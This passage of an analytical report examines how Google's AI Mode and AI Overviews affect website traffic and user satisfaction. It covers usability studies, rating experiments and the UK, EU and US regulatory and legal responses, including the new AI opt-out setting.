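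Sussman suggests that AI Mode's links were often broken, out of date or off target, or that people clicked to check one claim and left once they had confirmed it. Some visitors may also have already made up their minds and needed only the page where they could buy. A visit to a broken link is worth nothing to a website, a quick check earns a publisher a little advertising money, and a ready buyer is worth more than almost any other visitor. Sussman says iPullRank's clients have seen conversion rates more than 50% higher for visitors from AI services, but does not give a separate rate for AI Mode.

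The questions people asked may also explain the difference. AI Mode's early users often went to programming sites, where someone may copy a few lines of code from one page and leave. People chose when to use AI Mode, so the same questions might have led to equally short visits from ordinary Google. The averages also varied widely during the three months.

### When people leave AI Mode to buy or choose

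Search marketers who are less worried about AI Mode argue that the loss of clicks depends on what people are trying to do. Agarwal and Sen's results for AI Overviews fit this idea. Overviews appeared on 53% of searches for information but only 6% of searches about buying or doing something, according to Southern. This is part of the reason shopping sites lose little to AI Overviews. AI Mode answers nearly every query, so shopping sites don't have the same protection from it.

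The evidence on AI Mode comes from three usability studies, in which researchers recorded people doing set tasks. In the study by Olivo, who founded the healthcare marketing firm Sagapixel, 69% of sessions led to a website. The second is Indig and Johnson's 2025 study for Growth Memo. In the third, Citation Labs' *The Funnel's New Gatekeeper* (2026), people clicked nothing in 64% of AI Mode tasks. Citation Labs sells services that help companies appear in AI answers, and it also sponsored the Growth Memo study.

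| Study | Participants | Tasks | Sponsor | AI Mode tasks with a website visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olivo | 52 people in the US and Canada | Finding a dentist, a Botox provider and a dermatologist | Sagapixel | 69% |
| Indig and Johnson | 37 US adults | Seven tasks, including two that ended with an item in a shopping cart | Citation Labs | 22.4% |
| Citation Labs | 48 people in the US | Shortlisting televisions, washers and dryers, laptops and car insurance | Citation Labs | 23% |

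Olivo's participants started in AI Mode but were free to look elsewhere. Only 27% felt ready to choose a clinic from the AI answer alone. They checked 3.7 results on average, so a clinic did not need to be first on the list to get attention. But 74% read reviews on Google's own business listings, where patients can choose or reject a clinic before opening its website.

Search Engine Land published these results as evidence that AI Mode will not take a business's most valuable traffic. The study can't show that, because nobody did the same tasks on ordinary Google. If 90% of the sessions would have led to a website there, AI Mode cut the number that did by nearly a quarter. Olivo also expects people making less important choices, such as where to get a flu shot, to be more likely to choose without clicking.

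Indig and Johnson concluded that people leave AI Mode only when they are ready to buy. Two of their seven tasks, choosing a waterproof canvas bag and something to tidy desk cables, produced 75 clicks, or about two-thirds of the total. But in both tasks, participants were told to put the product in a shopping cart on the seller's website. Those two tasks averaged about one click per attempt, while the other five averaged about one click for every five attempts. Eric Van Buskirk, who directed the study, acknowledged that the instructions account for most of the clicks.

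The tasks in which participants could stay in AI Mode are more informative. Participants hardly clicked when they compared two products, such as a sleep-tracking ring and a smartwatch.

Citation Labs did compare AI Mode with ordinary Google, and found that people visited an outside website in 67% of the ordinary search tasks, almost three times the rate in AI Mode. The ordinary searches covered only laptops and insurance, but the choice of products does not explain the gap, because about 77% of AI Mode participants clicked nothing on those same two tasks. The comparison is also limited because it includes only 36 ordinary search tasks, and participants did them after two tasks in AI Mode, which may have changed how they searched.

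On ordinary Google, people often visited websites to find and compare options. In AI Mode, they usually visited them to check the price or details of a product they already had in mind, most often at the electronics retailer Best Buy. However, Citation Labs asked participants only to make a shortlist. A real buyer would probably visit at least one more website to pay.

These rates could be too high or too low. The tasks were set, and someone asked to imagine having a mole may check fewer clinics than a worried patient would. But Citation Labs excluded 14 people whose answers showed too little thought or engagement, and some of them may have been the quickest to accept whatever AI Mode suggested. Its report also gives conflicting figures for how often people took their shortlist straight from the AI answer: 74%, 88%, and 117 of 147 tasks (about 80%). The large difference between AI Mode and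 ordinary Google is more believable than any exact percentage.

### Which websites lose valuable visits

In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, a study of ChatGPT, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) argue that a website's ability to keep its traffic depends on whether it meets a need that an AI answer can't. For example, an answer can replace a page about skin cancer but not a skin clinic.

Suppose a health information site gets 1,000 visits a month from Google and earns 2 cents from each, while a skin clinic gets ten new patients a month from 100 Google visits. If both lose 40% of these visits, the information site's monthly income from them falls from $20 to $12. The clinic may still get ten patients if the missing visitors phone it from Google's listing, or if they were never likely to book. If they were as likely to book as the remaining visitors and went to another clinic, it gets six.

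Skin clinics as a group would lose few patients to AI Mode, because people with a worrying mole still need someone to examine it. AI Mode mainly affects which clinic they choose. Health information sites as a group can lose readers, because the AI answer replaces what they offer.

Shops and hotels resemble the clinic, and encyclopedias and how-to sites resemble the information site. Review sites are harder to place because their readers may be about to spend a lot of money, but the sites provide advice, which AI Mode can summarize. When Indig and Johnson asked participants to compare two business credit cards, there were very few clicks, and 83% of them went to review sites. A search can therefore be valuable to the company that makes the sale even if the site that helped the buyer decide gets nothing.

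ChatGPT's links show a similar pattern. In US browsing records from October 2024 to July 2025, Shi and colleagues found that sites funded by advertising received a smaller share of visits from ChatGPT than of visits from Google, while reference sites and online tools received a larger share. The result for reference sites shows that people using ChatGPT still follow links to some sites that supply information, although ChatGPT sent far fewer visits overall than Google.

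### Influence without visits

Indig and Johnson argue that companies should now care more about influence than visits, because participants formed opinions of brands while reading AI Mode's answers. The Citation Labs study supports this for products, since in 74% of AI Mode tasks, participants' top choice was the item AI Mode listed first. A washing machine maker can gain a customer this way even if the buyer never opens its website.

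Click counts can also miss some of this influence. In 18% of the exits that Indig and Johnson recorded, people left AI Mode and went directly to another site without using a link. The site's owner would not be able to see that these visitors had come from AI Mode.

Influence is worth much less to a publisher, because a newspaper whose reporting AI Mode uses in an answer has no product for the reader to buy later in a shop. Agarwal and Sen point out that visits let publishers turn occasional readers into subscribers and learn what their audience wants. Publishers don't get these benefits from a link that few people click.

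Even for companies with something to sell, appearing in an AI answer may mainly help brands that people already know. Some participants in the Citation Labs study rejected unfamiliar insurers listed by AI Mode on name alone, without considering price or coverage. The study didn't track real purchases, so it can't show how many sales such appearances produce.

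## Whether AI Mode is worse for users

When a user doesn't click, a website loses a visitor, but the user may save time. Someone who gets a full answer from AI Mode in twenty seconds may not need the three websites they would otherwise have opened. If most of the lost clicks were like this, users would benefit even though publishers lost traffic.

### Searches that end well without a click

Search engineers long treated a search without a click as a failure. *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (Li, Huffman and Tokuda, 2009) introduced the term "good abandonment" for searches in which the user neither clicks nor searches again because the results page was enough.

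The three researchers, who worked at Google, sampled abandoned searches from its logs for autumn 2008 and judged from each query whether an ideal results page could have answered it. In the US, they judged that such a page could or might have answered 31.8% of abandoned searches on computers and 54.8% on phones. These are upper limits, and the researchers had to guess what each person wanted. Of the computer searches that an ideal page could or might have answered, 56% had a full or possible answer on the page Google actually returned, averaged over the US, Japan and China. At that rate, the results page may have answered about 18% of abandoned US computer searches.

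A search for a particular website, such as "myspace.com", can't end well without a click. Li and colleagues also ruled out good abandonment for "how to ace an amazon phone interview", since a useful answer needed more text than a results page could reasonably show. AI Mode can write several paragraphs on that question, so good abandonment should be possible for many more searches today.

Click records alone can't distinguish good abandonment, where people leave without clicking because they have their answer, from giving up. Williams, Kiselava and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*, point out that good abandonment undermines the usual measures of satisfaction, which rely on clicks and time spent on pages. Pew's browsing data on AI Overviews have the same problem. According to 9to5Google, people ended their session after 26% of searches with an AI summary and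 16% of those without one. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* counts a session as over when someone leaves the browser for five seconds or more. Some of these people had their answer, some had given up, and some may only have been checking a message.

Even a click is harder to interpret when the page has an AI answer. Researchers usually take a visit of more than 30 seconds as a sign that the user was satisfied. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* that a long visit after an AI summary may mean that the summary left something out, or that it made the person curious about a related subject. They therefore collected satisfaction scores directly from 31 people in a laboratory and about 5,400 users of an unnamed search engine.

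### How people rated Google after two weeks

At the end of the two weeks, Agarwal and Sen also asked participants to rate Google on scales from 1 to 5. The researchers had already paid the bonus and told participants that their answers would not affect their pay, so nobody had a financial reason to inflate their ratings. The table gives the April draft's averages for people who stayed in their group for the full two weeks.

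| Average score out of 5 | Ordinary Google | AI Overviews hidden | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall satisfaction with Google Search | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Ease of finding information | 4.1 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| Quality of information | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Trust in AI-generated information | 3.3 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Comfort with AI tools for finding information | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.3 |

The experiment by Stephanie Wang and colleagues also found lower satisfaction in AI Mode, but Agarwal and Sen's scores show more clearly how low it was. AI Mode averaged 2.9, just below the middle of the scale and far below the 4.0 for ordinary Google. "Mediocre" would describe that score better than the "poor" in Montti's headline.

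Ratings for ease of finding information fell by 1.2 points and for quality of information by 0.8. People seem to have had more trouble finding information than with its quality, which fits the complaints in the other experiment about reaching particular websites. Two weeks of AI Mode made people less happy with Google, but their trust in AI-generated information and comfort with AI tools hardly changed.

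Hiding AI Overviews made no difference to satisfaction, ease or quality. In the interview with Seufert, Agarwal suggested that people read an overview because it is at the top of the page, but are just as happy with the links when it is missing. He also warned that people might save a little effort with each overview but not remember the savings two weeks later. The survey could detect a large change, as the AI Mode scores show, but it may have missed a small one.

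Only people who kept using AI Mode for two weeks scored it, so Agarwal and Sen believe the average user's score would probably have been lower than 2.9. If 40% of the group left and would have given it a 2, the average for the whole group would be about 2.5.

Dropouts are very unlikely to have caused the gap. Even if half the group had dropped out and all of them would have given AI Mode a perfect 5, its average would be 3.95, still slightly below ordinary Google's.

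### Whether the low scores come from having no choice

The main objection to both experiments is that they sent people to AI Mode for every Google search. Normally, someone who wants their bank's website can use the ordinary results page and save AI Mode for harder questions. People in the comparison groups could do this too, since ordinary Google also offers AI Mode. The experiments therefore compared having both pages with having only AI Mode. Losing the ordinary page could lower satisfaction even if AI Mode were excellent for the questions people normally use it for.

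By a rough calculation, searches for a particular website could explain about half of the fall from ordinary Google's 4.0 to AI Mode's 2.9. They made up 18% of searches in Agarwal and Sen's June revision. If AI Mode deserved the lowest score, 1, for those searches and matched ordinary Google's 4.0 on all the others, its average would be about 3.5.

People don't weigh every search equally when they rate a search engine, though, and someone who struggled to reach their bank may remember that better than ten good answers. Searches for a website could explain the whole fall if they counted for about twice their share, but AI Mode would also have to have failed completely on every one of them and been as good as ordinary Google on everything else.

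People may also resent having a tool forced on them, however well it works. Stephanie Wang and colleagues' experiment partly tests this, because its third group lost both AI Overviews and AI Mode. The abstract, which Lazuk quotes, reports a worse experience only for people restricted to AI Mode, so losing an option doesn't seem to be enough to make people unhappy. But participants had used AI Mode for just 0.6% of their searches before the experiment, so few of them would have missed it, and losing the ordinary results page is a much bigger change.

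The AI Mode group in that experiment also felt less in control of their searches. That feeling could come from resentment or from answers that offer too few links, and the rating doesn't distinguish between them.

Unfamiliarity may also explain part of the dislike, since participants had only a week or two to get used to AI Mode and many had probably used the ordinary results page for years. People seem to change how they use AI Mode over time. Sussman found that the average AI Mode query grew from seven or eight words in May 2025 to ten or eleven in August, perhaps because people learned that details help. New users with different questions could also have raised the average.

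Practice would help less with the complaint that AI Mode makes it hard to reach a particular website, because the page's design causes the problem. A better model may not help much either. Agarwal and Sen collected their data in January and February 2026, before Google made Gemini 3.5 Flash the default. The newer model may write better answers, but the page still lacks the list of results.

How much the forced-use objection matters also depends on whether Google replaces its ordinary search page with AI Mode, which would put people in much the same position as the AI Mode groups in the experiments. Search Engine Journal reported in 2025 that Logan Kilpatrick, who leads Google's AI Studio, had said AI Mode would become the default way to search, though he soon qualified the remark.

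### What people who choose AI Mode think of it

Google says people like its AI features. Reid made this claim in August 2025 about AI Overviews and AI Mode together, and she gave no satisfaction scores.

Growing use is better evidence, because people rarely return to a tool they find useless. Many people evidently found AI Mode worth using for something, although almost all US searches still used the ordinary page in early 2026.

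How much people use AI Mode doesn't directly measure how satisfied they are with it, because some use the ordinary results page out of habit and Google promotes AI Mode. Some people also end up in AI Mode unintentionally after asking a follow-up question to an AI Overview. Molloy (2026), in *Why Wouldn’t Google’s AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*, exaggerates this by saying that AI Mode "triggers by default" when people search.

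In the most favorable survey, by Creative Strategies, 66% of respondents found AI Mode more helpful than traditional Search. 9to5Google says the respondents apparently knew the difference between AI Mode and AI Overviews, which many people could confuse. It does not report how many people answered or how Creative Strategies chose them.

A survey's result could depend heavily on whether it includes people who stopped using AI Mode. Suppose 100 people try AI Mode, 40 stop using it, and 40 of the remaining 60 prefer it to ordinary Search. In a survey of current users, 67% would prefer AI Mode. Among everyone who tried it, the share could be as low as 40%.

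Even a perfect survey of people who choose AI Mode could give a different answer from the experiments. Someone may find AI Mode more helpful for planning a holiday but hate having to use it to reach their email. The survey would record the first opinion, while the experiments' results would reflect both.

Broader surveys show much less enthusiasm. *Only 28% Of Americans Trust AI Search* (Jarboe, 2026) reports that YouGov found the US had the lowest trust in AI search of 19 markets. The question was about AI search in general, so people may have been thinking of ChatGPT or AI Overviews. Still, Agarwal and Sen recruited only in the US, and people in more trusting countries might have given AI Mode better scores.

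### What ratings miss

Ratings show how users felt about an answer, but users often don't know whether it was right or what it left out. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) gives an example from Google's AI search results. An answer stated that studies had found a higher risk of infection and bleeding in women who had an abortion, but the study it referred to had found those risks in women who had not had one. A reader who didn't open the study could easily have been satisfied with the answer.

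Aral and colleagues also compared the sources behind AI Overviews with ordinary search results. They ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025 and collected 2.8 million results from 243 countries. They did not study AI Mode.

Compared with the ordinary results, the overviews linked more often to the 1,000 most visited websites and less often to little-known ones. They also cited fewer sources that the database Media Bias/Fact Check rates as highly credible, and more that it rates as low in credibility. For every type of question, the AI answers varied less in content than the ordinary results. To check whether AI's uniform writing style explained this, the researchers had a model rewrite a quarter of both kinds of text in the same style, and the difference remained.

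Less variety does little harm when someone wants the height of a mountain, but it matters more when people disagree about the answer, as with a tax proposal or the best treatment for back pain. The credibility scores rate whole websites, so they don't show how often the overviews were wrong, because a site with a poor record can be right about a particular fact and an overview can misread a good source.

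These findings may not hold for AI Mode, because it runs many searches per question and could bring in more little-known websites. But a narrow choice of sources would be a bigger problem there, because AI Mode shows no ordinary results after the answer. Some participants in the experiment by Stephanie Wang and colleagues found AI Mode's range of sources too narrow, though a count of the sources might not confirm this.

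People are also poor at judging whether an AI answer deserves their trust. In a large experiment reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) found that links and citations made people trust AI search results more, even when the links were wrong or invented. The effect was stronger among people with less education and those who did not work in technology. Citations can therefore improve an answer's rating without the answer being more accurate.

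*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) describes two randomized experiments in which search tools based on language models halved the time people needed for a task. When the model was right, people were about as accurate as with traditional search, but when it was wrong, they relied on it too much. If AI Mode works the same way, it could save people time on most questions and mislead them on a few, and they would notice only the time saved.

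In October 2026, users in the US found that AI Mode itself would not say who had won the 2020 presidential election. Google attributed this to a technical gap. Molloy reports that Google's separate Gemini app correctly answered Joe Biden, and that journalists who connected through several other countries got a direct answer from AI Mode. The US users could see that the answer was missing, but readers may have no way to tell when AI Mode leaves a point out of a longer answer.

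### An experiment that would settle the question

The two experiments mainly measured what people lose when AI Mode replaces the ordinary results page. To find out whether AI Mode makes users better off, researchers would need to measure what people gain from having it as an extra option.

Researchers could randomly assign people to one of three versions of Google for several months: the ordinary page without AI Mode, the ordinary page with AI Mode as an option, or AI Mode alone. AI Overviews should be the same in the first two groups, so that any difference between them comes from AI Mode. Comparing the last two groups would show how losing the ordinary page affects users.

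The researchers should measure success as well as satisfaction. They could set some tasks with answers they can check, such as which of two washing machines uses less water. For people's own searches, they could ask a short question straight afterwards, which would catch small gains in convenience that people might forget in two weeks. A few days later, they could ask whether the information turned out to be right. Repeating the ratings each month would show whether people came to like AI Mode more as they got used to it.

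People who can choose whether to use AI Mode rarely do, which makes its effect on them hard to detect. Suppose they used it for 1% of their searches, and it raised the success rate on those searches from 70% to 80%. The success rate across all searches would rise by only a tenth of a percentage point. Researchers would need more than three million searches in each group to have a good chance of detecting that gain. If each person made about 100 searches in two weeks, a two-week study would need roughly 33,000 people per group. Google could easily run an experiment that large, but few universities could.

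In a smaller experiment, whenever a participant chose AI Mode, a browser extension could randomly send them either there or to the ordinary results page. This would compare the two on the searches for which people choose AI Mode. About 600 such searches would be enough to detect the same 10-point difference in success. If people used AI Mode for 0.6% of their searches, about a thousand participants could make that many in two weeks.

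This design would have its own bias in favor of AI Mode, because people who chose AI Mode but got the ordinary page would be annoyed and rate that page lower. The share of correct answers would be more reliable than the satisfaction scores.

Google can also test changes on millions of users without asking anyone to install an extension. Agarwal told Seufert that Google "must have done that internally" for AI Overviews.

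## What websites and regulators can do

Since 31 August 2026, website owners anywhere have been able to remove a site from Google's AI answers without losing its place in the ordinary search results. Google created the setting after an order from the CMA, the UK competition regulator. Very few sites seem to have used it, and publishers and regulators disagree about whether a right to opt out is enough.

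### What it used to cost to leave

Until 2026, a site could stay out of AI Overviews only by blocking Google's crawler or forbidding snippets, and both reduced its visitors. According to Liu, the CMA has cited a 2019 Google experiment in which showing results in a form similar to links without snippets cut traffic to news publishers by 45%. Only 0.2% of the listings in Liu's data had no snippet.

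Some scholars call this arrangement a tie, in which a company refuses to supply something its partners can't do without unless they also accept a second deal. Websites needed a place in Google Search, and to get it they had to supply content for AI answers. The tie may have let Google avoid paying for content that rival AI companies had to buy, because the rivals had no comparable search traffic to offer. It also saved Google from negotiating with millions of sites.

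Tying a site's appearance in search results to its appearance in AI answers keeps the site in those answers only if it would otherwise leave. Nobody could test whether sites would leave without a penalty while they all faced the same one for leaving.

### The UK order and Google's new setting

In October 2025 the CMA designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, which lets the regulator set rules for the company's conduct. It issued its first such rule on 3 June 2026. The CMA's *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* names both AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google must let publishers withhold their pages from these features and must not rank them lower for doing so. It must also give publishers detailed figures on how users engage with their content there, and take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately. The order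 covers AI answers shown to people in the UK and runs until October 2030.

Google announced its new setting on the same day and honored it for some UK site owners from 17 June, before the worldwide launch. Google says a site that uses the setting disappears from AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover within one or two days. An owner can apply it to a whole domain or to one directory, so a newspaper could withhold its recipes and leave its news in. The order also requires Google to offer a control for single pages by March 2027.

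A website owner can't opt out of AI Mode and stay in AI Overviews. Several publishers asked for separate controls, partly because owners may feel they have to be in AI Overviews, given how prominent these are on the results page. Google told the CMA that the two features increasingly work as one. In *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), which gives the reasons for the order, the CMA declined to require separate controls, saying that they might make the choice too complicated and that it had seen no evidence they were necessary.

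For the first three months, owners also had to decide without knowing how many clicks they would give up. Southern (2026) had pointed out this problem in June in *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out*. Most of the order took effect on 3 December. Dobler (2026) reports in *Google muss ab 3. Dezember Klicks aus AI Overviews in Großbritannien ausweisen* that from then on, Google must show site owners their clicks from AI Overviews for users in Britain. Google added clicks to Search Console two days before that deadline.

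### How many sites have left

Only a site's owner can see whether the setting is on, so Liu looked for its effects. A site that opts out should keep its rank in the ordinary results but disappear from the sources of AI Overviews. Liu searched for this pattern in archived US results pages for about 129,000 keywords. Each keyword had two pages from before 31 August and one from after. The pages included 202,335 sites. About 22,000 of these already blocked at least one AI crawler, so they had the clearest record of refusing AI.

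A second set of records listed each site's 50 most recent citations in AI Overviews. One week after the setting became available, AI Overviews were still citing more than 99.5% of the 14,871 AI-blocking sites with a full record.

The results pages show no sign of a later exit either. Many small sites go uncited by chance, so Liu compared the share of uncited sites before and after the change. Among sites that block Google-Extended and ranked on only one page in a period, 62% to 64% went uncited before 31 August and about 62% afterwards.

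That comparison could miss a small exit, because the share would have risen by only about one point if 3% of those sites had left. Liu therefore followed the same sites on the same keywords and compared blockers with non-blockers. After the change, the rate at which AI Overviews cited the typical Google-Extended blocker rose by 1.1 percentage points relative to non-blockers, from a starting rate of 43%. A more cautious estimate, which allows for a slow rise that had already begun, ranges from a fall of 0.9 points to a rise of 1.5. Even a fall of 0.9 points would mean that the share of blockers that left was only about 2 percentage points higher than the share of non-blockers that left.

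Liu also tracked 423 large AI-blocking sites individually and found one possible withdrawal, by Reuters. In November, Reuters ranked on 108 results pages with an AI Overview, and none of the overviews cited it. Reuters has not said whether it used the setting, though one of its executives said in June that the company would probably test it. Penske Media and Chegg, which had both sued Google over AI Overviews, stayed in them. AI Overviews cited Penske's sites on 38% of the pages where those sites ranked before the change and on 43% in October and November.

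Websites have reacted faster to earlier controls, although eleven weeks is a short time. Of the much-cited sites in Liu's sample that now block OpenAI's training crawler, at least 38% did so within 30 days of being able to. Google-Extended spread more slowly, and at least 20% of the sites that now block it did so in the first 30 days.

Liu observed only AI Overviews. One setting controls both features, so a site that still appears in AI Overviews can't have removed all its pages from AI Mode. But its owner may dislike AI Mode and stay in both only to appear in AI Overviews, and the data can't show how common that is.

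### Why a site may stay

A website that has lost traffic to AI answers can lose more by opting out of them. In Agarwal and Sen's June revision, AI Overviews removed 25 clicks to outside websites from every 100 searches where they appeared, leaving 37. Radsch reports that links inside the overview accounted for about 7% of the outside clicks on those searches, or roughly 3 of the 37.

If one cited site leaves, Google can write the overview from other pages, so the 25 missing clicks don't come back. The site loses its share of the 3 clicks, and a competitor can take its place. A typical site therefore has a reason to stay, even though websites together would regain the 25 clicks if they all left and Google could no longer write the overview.

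A site with information that nobody else has is in a better position to leave AI Overviews. Without its pages, the overview may be thin or missing, and people may scroll down to the site's ordinary link. AI Mode has no ordinary link for people to click instead, so a site that leaves it loses more clicks per search.

Liu suggests some owners may be waiting for evidence or for others to go first. Google also reportedly pays about a hundred invited publishers when their content contributes to an AI answer, which gives them another reason to stay.

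### One site that left for four weeks

By late November, Zyppy, a firm that advises websites on search, was the only site owner known to have said publicly that it had used the setting. It took its site out of Google's AI features on 1 September and put it back on 29 September. Shepard (2026) reports in *We Opted Out of Google AI Search* that the site had been getting 500 to 1,000 impressions a day in AI features and lost nearly all of them within an hour.

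Search Console did not yet separate clicks from AI features, so Shepard estimated them by comparing total clicks with and without the opt-out. He concluded that about 0.9% of AI impressions had led to a click, compared with 0.4% of the site's impressions overall. At that rate, AI features supplied about 10% of the site's impressions and about 21% of its clicks. Ordinary links also got slightly fewer clicks during the opt-out. Shepard thinks this is because people are more likely to click a site they see twice. Including that decline, he puts the total loss at 23% of the site's clicks.

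These percentages are based on very few visits. At 500 to 1,000 impressions a day, a 0.9% rate is about 5 to 9 clicks a day, or 130 to 250 over the four weeks, so one popular article could change the result. In *Google AI Overviews & AI Mode 0.9% Click-Through Rate*, Schwartz (2026) reports that Zyppy had published new posts and that searches for its name had affected its average ranking. There was also no similar site to compare Zyppy with.

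Small changes in the inputs also change the 21% estimate. Shepard considers any rate from 0.7% to 1.1% reasonable, which would put the share of clicks between about 18% and 28%. In an earlier post quoted by Schwartz, he gave the AI share of impressions as 8% instead of 10%, which would lower the estimate to about 18%. Zyppy had also worked to get its pages cited in AI answers, so most sites probably depend less on those answers.

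The test shows what one site, Zyppy, lost by leaving Google's AI features while AI Overviews still appeared on the results pages and cited other sites. The 21% figure doesn't show that AI features increased Zyppy's traffic, because the site might have received far more clicks if Google had shown no AI answers to anyone. The figure also combines AI Overviews with AI Mode.

### Four remedies in dispute

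The CMA expects the opt-out to strengthen publishers' position in negotiating content deals. Publishers can now credibly threaten to opt out because doing so no longer means losing search traffic. That threat may get them better terms even if they never opt out, so the low number of withdrawals doesn't prove that the right is useless.

Agarwal and Sen object that the AI answer keeps people from visiting websites whether or not a particular publisher has opted out. A publisher's threat to opt out is also weak when Google can easily replace that publisher's pages. Some organisations, including DMG Media, asked the CMA to make Google get permission before using any content. Websites would then be left out of AI answers by default, and Google would have to persuade their owners to join. The CMA did not adopt this proposal.

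Payment would help publishers even when nobody clicks. If a visit is worth 2 cents on average, websites lose 50 cents when AI Overviews remove 25 clicks from 100 searches. Google could pay a fee each time it cites a page, but sites it doesn't cite also lose visits and would get nothing. Agarwal and Sen consider such a fee a possible intermediate step. They warn that it would not replace the other benefits of visits, and that licensing could make publishers financially dependent on Google. Large publishers could also negotiate deals that small ones can't get.

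A French press association has asked the national competition authority to make Google pay for AI Overviews (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*). The UK's CMA has left payment for later, saying it will work on further measures "if needed" to ensure a fair exchange of value.

Clearer credit and links would help readers check an answer, and the UK order already requires them. But they would restore little of the traffic that websites lost to AI Overviews. Even if better links doubled the 3 clicks per 100 searches that come from inside the overview, without taking any from the ordinary results, websites would recover only about a tenth of the 25 clicks they lost.

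Links could matter more in AI Mode, where they are the main route to a website. Agarwal and Sen suggest making source links much more prominent and trying page designs that keep a clear path to the original content. Their results suggest that moving overviews lower on the page would also help.

Collective bargaining is meant to address Google's ability to replace any one site. If hundreds of news publishers negotiated together, Google would find it much harder to write good answers about the news without them. Liu argues that the terms on which Google uses publishers' content are more likely to improve what they are paid than each site's right to leave is.

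A group like this is hard to hold together because any member that stops cooperating gets the citations the others have given up. Competition law also often restricts rivals from negotiating jointly unless lawmakers make an exception. Agarwal and Sen point out that AI answers could get worse for users if publishers withheld good content together.

Even a legal right to payment may not be enough. Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen, who criticize opt-outs, told the CMA that an EU copyright directive had let publishers refuse the use of their content or charge for it, but that Google's stronger bargaining position had undermined the directive. They proposed mandatory licensing instead.

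### The European investigation

The European Commission opened an investigation on 9 December 2025. According to Liu, the Commission is examining whether Google used publishers' content for AI Overviews without letting them refuse. If it decides that the new setting gives publishers a real choice, that part of the case will be much weaker.

The Commission has asked publishers what they think of the setting. *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that answers were due on 28 August. Google made the setting available worldwide three days later, so most European publishers had to judge it before they could try it.

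At the end of October, five French publisher groups added evidence to the European Commission's case from the launch of AI Overviews in France on 22 July (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). The Commission was still examining the case in late November, and it can fine Google up to 10% of the company's worldwide annual revenue.

### The American cases

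In the United States, publishers have lost twice before Judge Amit Mehta, who ruled in 2024 that Google holds an illegal monopoly in general search. In September 2025, he refused to order Google to offer publishers an opt-out. He accepted that publishers faced new challenges but wrote that "there can be no cure without evidence to support it".

The second defeat came on 30 September 2026, when Mehta dismissed the lawsuits by Chegg, an education company, and Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety. He ruled that their claims "fail to get out of the starting gate" (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*).

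The companies had argued that Google made them supply content for AI answers in exchange for search traffic. Rao (2026), in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*, reports that Mehta found only an "expectation" behind this exchange, not an agreement with Google. According to 久遠 (2026), in *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下* on the Japanese trade site Media Innovation, Mehta also found that the companies had not shown that search and AI answers were separate products, which a tying claim requires, and had defined the market too vaguely for their claim of attempted monopolization. Mehta did not rule on their state law claims. Both companies have appealed.

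Better evidence about clicks probably would not have saved the Chegg and Penske lawsuits, though it could have helped publishers in 2025. Both companies lost at the start of their cases on whether the conduct they alleged would break the law, and a judge deciding that question normally assumes the alleged facts are true.

### Which cases cover AI Mode

Most of the public argument has been about AI Overviews, but several of the official proceedings reach further.

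| Proceeding | State in early December 2026 | Features it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| UK order | In force since 3 December, with page-level control due in March 2027 | AI Overviews and AI Mode, by name |
| European Commission investigation | Open | Mainly AI Overviews, though the setting it asked publishers about also covers AI Mode |
| French request for payment | Before the national competition authority | AI Overviews |
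| US search monopoly case | Judge refused a publisher opt-out in September 2025 | Google's AI products in general |
| Chegg and Penske lawsuits | Dismissed, on appeal | AI Overviews and other AI search features |

The description of the lawsuits comes from Slashdot's *Judge Dismisses Chegg and Penske Antitrust Lawsuits Targeting Google AI Search* (2026). Chegg and Penske sued in 2025, the year AI Mode launched, and their complaints centered on AI Overviews.

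No authority appears to have based a decision on either 2026 experiment so far. The US ruling on remedies came before both, and the UK order, issued by the CMA, came before the study by Wang and colleagues. Agarwal and Sen's April draft was available when the CMA issued its order, but in its reasons for requiring the opt-out, the CMA cited responses to its consultation rather than the experiment.

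Radsch wants the European Commission and the competition authorities of Britain, Brazil and India to use Agarwal and Sen's results, and says all four are examining Google's AI search. The results would be most useful for showing harm from AI Overviews. The experiment by Wang and colleagues offers stronger evidence on AI Mode, because so many people left Agarwal and Sen's AI Mode group. Neither experiment can establish that Google broke the law. Agarwal and Sen say theirs does not define a market or show that Google shut out competitors, and a court would need evidence on both.
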